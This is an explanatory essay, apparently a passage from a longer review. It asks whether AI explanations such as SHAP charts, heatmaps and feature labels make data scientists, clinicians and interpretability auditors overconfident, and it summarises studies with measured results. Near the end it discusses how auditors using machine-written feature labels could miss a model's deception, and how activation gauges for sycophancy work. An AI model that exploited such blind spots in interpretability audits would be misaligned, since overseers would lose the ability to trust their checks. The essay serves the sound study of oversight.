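Shallow reading explains overreliance more easily than overconfidence. A loan officer who skips the chart will miss any mistake it could have revealed, but skipping it gives the officer no reason to feel surer. Something else has to raise the officer's confidence, such as the chart's presence, the length of the text beside it, or a glimpse of a long bar for debt collections. Careful reading could correct these impressions. Shallow reading therefore seems to allow presence and length to raise confidence, rather than raising it separately.

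Other mechanisms can make people overconfident even when they read explanations carefully. Two models can produce identical SHAP charts and still respond differently when an applicant pays off a debt, so even the most careful reader can be wrong about what the model would do. The property experts in Bauer and colleagues' experiment evidently took in the SHAP values, because they changed their beliefs in response, but they gave less weight to values that contradicted what they already believed. If Koehler is right that people become more confident by imagining that an answer is true, studying a one-sided rationale could increase their overconfidence.

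Shallow reading may still add to overconfidence by keeping people from finding reasons for doubt. In Warren and colleagues' study, for instance, fact-checkers opened fewer source documents when they had explanations, but felt no less confident.

An experiment that varied both incentives and padding would help to settle this. Researchers could offer half of the participants a large bonus for catching mistakes, add empty sentences to half of the explanations, and ask everyone how sure they were. If padding raised confidence only among people without the bonus, length would persuade people only when they read shallowly. If the bonus lowered unjustified confidence equally for short and long explanations, failing to check would cause overconfidence regardless of length.

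## Are data scientists and clinicians less susceptible?

Expertise seems to make people somewhat warier of AI explanations, but it doesn't reliably help them notice errors. A data scientist at the loan officer's bank should know what a SHAP chart leaves out, and an officer with decades of experience should notice when a model's reasons make no sense. Yet in studies, data scientists have missed obvious faults in the data behind such charts, and clinicians have followed a biased model even when a heatmap showed that it was using the wrong part of an X-ray. Few of these studies compared experts who saw explanations with similar experts who did not, so they often show that experts were confident but not that the explanations made them confident.

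### The faults data scientists missed

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work and then built those problems into an exercise. In it, eleven other data scientists at a large technology company explored the US census data used in Kaur's 2024 experiment, with a model that again predicted who had a high income. Six had charts from a GAM, and five had SHAP charts. The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, so the model's predictions jumped at that age.

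| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Average age filled in for some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features containing the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Model trained on data from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

The data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

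The average of 2.5 makes the group look better than it was, because people could spot the last two problems without finding anything odd in a chart. Anyone might doubt that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today. The other four problems gave the group 44 chances to notice a fault, and it noticed 11, an average of one per person.

Some participants explained the faults away. One saw the jump at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average incomes, found that they matched SHAP's output for age, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But that check used the same altered data, so it would have matched whether or not the ages were genuine. The same person also relied on the tool's reputation, reasoning that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

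These comments fit confirmation bias and shallow reading, but the exercise can't show that the charts caused either, because everyone had charts. People without them might have missed even more. A rating of 5.6 for understanding a chart is also compatible with missing a fault in the data, since someone can correctly read that income jumps at 38 without asking why.

Baghele (2021) repeated the exercise with ten data scientists and credit-risk data in *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, a master's thesis written with the Dutch bank ING. The data scientists noticed about two of seven problems and rated their understanding at 4.91. However, nine of the ten noticed the artificial jump, and on average they rated their likelihood of deploying the model at only 2.85 out of 7. None cited the tools' popularity as a reason for trust.

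Baghele found little sign that people relied on the charts too much. More often, they noticed something odd and moved on. One participant wondered aloud why a jump occurred, called it interesting, and still rated both their understanding and the explanation's reasonableness at 7. Doubt about a detail evidently doesn't always lower confidence in the explanation as a whole.

### Explanations with the wrong names

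Kaur and colleagues followed their exercise with a survey of 197 people who used machine learning. About half saw the normal GAM or SHAP charts. The rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. If people react only to the presence of an explanation, rearranging the names should make no difference.

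| | GAM compared with SHAP | Scrambled compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at reading the charts | Higher | No significant difference |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | Higher | No significant difference |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower, but only with scrambled charts | Lower |
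| Rating of the model's readiness for deployment | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The first two results for scrambled charts are unsurprising. One question asked for the third most important feature according to the explanation, and a scrambled chart shows that as clearly as a normal one.

The last two rows are harder to reconcile. Scrambling made people doubt the model, so they had taken in at least some of the content, but they were no less willing to deploy it. Across all the groups, about two-thirds of people rated the model as ready. Some justified their rating with a story about the chart. One person who saw scrambled names thought it made sense that a college education, full-time work and being white indicated a high income.

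Other respondents barely used the charts. They cited the model's performance figures or their own experience, and the model was right about 90% of the time on test data whichever chart they saw. That would keep the deployment ratings steady across charts even if having a chart had no effect on them. The survey had no group without charts, so it can't show whether charts made people more willing to deploy the model.

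Survey participants' confidence in their understanding of the charts was at least partly justified. GAM users felt surer than SHAP users that they understood the charts, and they also read them more accurately. They found the charts less mentally demanding and were more suspicious of the model when the names were scrambled. Across the whole survey, people who were more confident in their understanding tended to read the charts more accurately (a correlation of 0.49).

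But reading a chart takes less knowledge than understanding what it measures. When the researchers asked what the scores on the charts of single predictions represented, only 5.6% of people described them accurately, and 54.6% showed no understanding. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. A person could therefore pick out the longest bar, be justifiably sure of it, and still be wrong about what its length meant. The illusion may be about what the scores mean, although the survey did not ask people how sure they were of that.

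Experience helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less ready to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. Kaur and colleagues call both of these links with confidence strong, but the correlations were −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounted for about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence. One person with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the scrambled charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the jump in income around age 38.

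The sample may also have been less expert than the term "data scientist" suggests. The researchers recruited partly through social media and accepted anyone who rated their own experience as at least 3 out of 7. They discarded 56 of 253 responses because they contained gibberish or repeated text.

### What experts' caution consists of

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) checked more carefully who was an expert. The researchers first recruited through public forums and LinkedIn, and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. But in interviews, most of these respondents did not seem to know what their scores implied, and they were using generative AI during the study. Asking people to rate their own AI literacy did not help either, because almost everyone rated themselves highly. The researchers started again through universities and professional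 networks, and used both interviews and test scores to identify 12 experts and 11 novices.

The participants explored data on Titanic passengers using SHAP charts of a model that predicted who survived. They thought aloud as they worked, then answered ten multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%. Average confidence was 5.95 out of 7 for novices and 6.1 for experts.

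A gap of 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance with so few people, so it doesn't show that experts were worse. The questions also suited the novices, who studied every chart closely, whereas experts skimmed the ones that looked familiar. Still, the experts were no less confident than the novices, although they talked about SHAP far more sceptically.

The experts' scepticism was mostly about the tool. They began with a hypothesis about the data and used SHAP to check it, often alongside their own code. They asked how SHAP calculated its values, and several said they would rather plot the data directly. Novices tended to accept the charts as true. One recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, the reverse of what happened on the Titanic, and was reassured when an individual prediction seemed to agree.

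Several of the experts noticed signs of bias in the charts and blamed SHAP, when the cause was the data or the model. Only two distinguished flaws in SHAP from flaws in the data or model. Suppose a SHAP chart correctly shows that a credit model relies heavily on an applicant's postcode. A data scientist who concludes that SHAP is unreliable may discard the chart and keep the flawed model, and so be overconfident in the model despite being sceptical of explanations.

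Many experts also stopped consulting some of the charts once they felt they understood enough, and relied on intuitions from their first look at the data. One described trying to justify the explanations against their own intuition. Similarly, when SHAP values contradicted the property experts' beliefs, the experts changed their firmest beliefs the least. Expertise may make people less easily swayed by a chart but more attached to what they already think.

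These experts were early in their careers. All the participants were between 21 and 30, and the experts rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the novices. People with twenty years of practice might behave differently. But in Kaur's 2024 experiment, practitioners with explanation tools were less accurate than those who had to write code, so people who know how to check a model may not do it when they have a chart.

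### Clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians usually know less than data scientists about machine learning but more about the cases. A heatmap should let them use that knowledge to check whether the model's output is based on the right part of the body.

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 test of this idea by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw an AI's ratings alone, and the rest also saw a heatmap on the chest X-ray.

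Some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist reports how far each kind of help changed that figure:

| | AI's rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
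| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost to the biased model, and that improvement was not statistically significant. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had thought the heatmaps were obvious and were surprised that clinicians didn't notice the problem.

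The heatmaps failed to warn the clinicians about the biased model, but they did no detectable harm. This result is sometimes taken to mean that explanations made the clinicians more gullible. If the mere presence of an explanation had reassured them, they should have followed the biased model more often when it came with a heatmap. Instead, adding a heatmap improved accuracy by 2.2 points with the biased model and by 1.5 with the standard one.

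Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means before it can help them. Someone who knows a lot about lungs may not know that colour over the bones is a sign of a bad model. The clinicians may also have ignored the heatmaps or glanced at them too briefly. The results don't show whether they felt sure of their wrong diagnoses. In the X-ray experiment with 220 physicians, most also missed the right diagnosis when the AI was wrong.

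### Newer trials that recorded clinicians' confidence

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in the UK estimated the age of foetuses from 65 ultrasound images. They did so alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of the model's training images, as a sonographer might say that a foetus looks like another seen at 30 weeks.

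| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Mean confidence (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The explanation raised confidence slightly (p = .014) without significantly improving accuracy (p = .6). Cohen and colleagues' staged puzzles showed a similar pattern, and this study has the same weakness, because everyone saw the explanation on their third pass. The average error also fell by 1.4 days, which might be a real improvement that ten people are too few to confirm, in which case the extra confidence was justified.

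The clinicians' experience did not predict who benefited from the explanations. Those who said the explanations had helped them were mostly the ones whose errors fell (a correlation of −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). They seem to have had some insight into whether the explanations were useful, which suggests their sense of being helped was not a complete illusion. Their trust in the model did not rise. Nicolson and colleagues think some clinicians lost trust because the model's reasons didn't match how they judge images themselves.

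Results for medical geneticists were more encouraging. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 geneticists to diagnose genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of children's faces. They answered and rated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's probabilities. Thirteen also saw a heatmap and a score for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had mattered. The AI was right about two-thirds of the photographs.

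| Change after seeing the AI's output | Probabilities only | Probabilities and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence when the AI was right (5-point scale) | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (5-point scale) | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The heatmaps did not make the geneticists more accurate, but with heatmaps the geneticists' confidence rose more when the AI was right and fell more when it was wrong. Averaged over all the photographs, confidence rose by about 0.22 with heatmaps and 0.18 without them. An experimenter who looked only at the average would have seen a slightly larger rise in confidence with no gain in accuracy, and might have called it overconfidence.

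Sümer and colleagues report no significance test for these differences in confidence, and the groups were small. The geneticists still adopted the AI's mistakes when they saw heatmaps. They gave up about as many right answers as the other group, though they were perhaps less sure when they did so. Lower confidence might matter in a clinic, where a doctor who is unsure can order a genetic test.

Explanations can improve experts' accuracy when they use terms the expert can check. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, trained a model on features dermatologists use to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The model named the features it found in an image and marked where they were. With these explanations, 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% accuracy (weighting melanomas and harmless moles equally), compared with 79.9%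 when they saw only the AI's diagnosis. The gain was significant, though 20 of the 76 did worse. The dermatologists always saw the explanations on a second look at the same images, so part of the gain could have come from looking again.

A plain heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not which features it detected there, so an expert has less to check. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant increase. Chanda and colleagues mention earlier dermatology studies in which explanations raised doctors' confidence and trust. If accuracy also rises, as it did for the neurosurgeons, some of that confidence may be justified.

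### Researchers who inspect language models

Some researchers and auditors study a language model's internals. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these down into "features", each of which may correspond to a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge or flattery. Other tools draw circuit diagrams, which show how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. Feature labels and circuit diagrams are also explanations, and the people who use them are among the most expert users of any explanations of AI.

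No published experiment seems to have measured whether such tools make researchers or auditors overconfident, so the idea that the mechanisms affect these groups is an inference from studies of other people and other explanations.

This inference is plausible for feature labels, because a language model often writes them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the procedure. The model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short label describing what they have in common. It then uses the label to predict how strongly other passages will activate the feature. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

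Suppose a feature labelled "coffee" activates on 700 passages about coffee and 300 about coffins. A researcher who reads only the 20 strongest examples may find that they all mention coffee and feel sure of the label, though these were the examples most likely to fit it. The coffin passages would lower the label's score, but the score alone wouldn't show what the label had missed. If a feature were labelled "deception", the same mistake could lead an auditor to conclude that a model was being honest because the feature didn't activate.

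Researchers can check explanations better than most users can, because they can strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label implies. But the data scientists with SHAP charts could also have tested their ideas with code, and many did not. An experiment could adapt the scrambled names from the 2020 survey by showing auditors either real or shuffled feature labels. The auditors would predict how the model would behave and state the probability that each prediction was right. If the mere presence of labels inflates confidence, auditors with shuffled labels should be as confident as those with real ones.

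The nearest evidence comes from ordinary users. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), people recruited online designed a chatbot for emotional support by writing its instructions. Some saw a diagram of how strongly the model's activations pointed towards traits such as empathy and sycophancy. The diagram made them trust the chatbot more but did not change how they revised its instructions. The mere presence of a technical display may have raised their trust, or the diagram may have reassured them that their chatbot was turning out as they intended.

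The same researchers then tested confidence directly, with 246 people and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), they describe how they calculated each trait's score. For sycophancy, they took the model's average activations when it was sycophantic and subtracted its average activations when it was honest. This gives a direction, v. They then measured how far the model's current activations, a, extended in that direction:

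score = (a · v) / |v|²

If each list had only two numbers, with v = (2, 0) and a = (3, 1), the score would be 6 / 4 = 1.5. The software calculates the score just before the chatbot replies, so the display can change with every message.

People predicted the chatbot's behaviour from its instructions, talked to it, and then judged how it had behaved. Those who saw the scores were better at both predicting and judging its behaviour, by about 0.36 standard deviations, and were less overconfident about their ability to predict it. A display that changed during the conversation worked better than a fixed one.

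So information about a model's internals can reduce overconfidence, at least among people with no technical training. But these users received a gauge of six familiar traits, which they could compare with the conversation in front of them. The researchers had also tested the gauge against chatbots instructed to show each trait to a known degree. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour instead has thousands of features with machine-written labels, and may never see the behaviour that would prove a label wrong.
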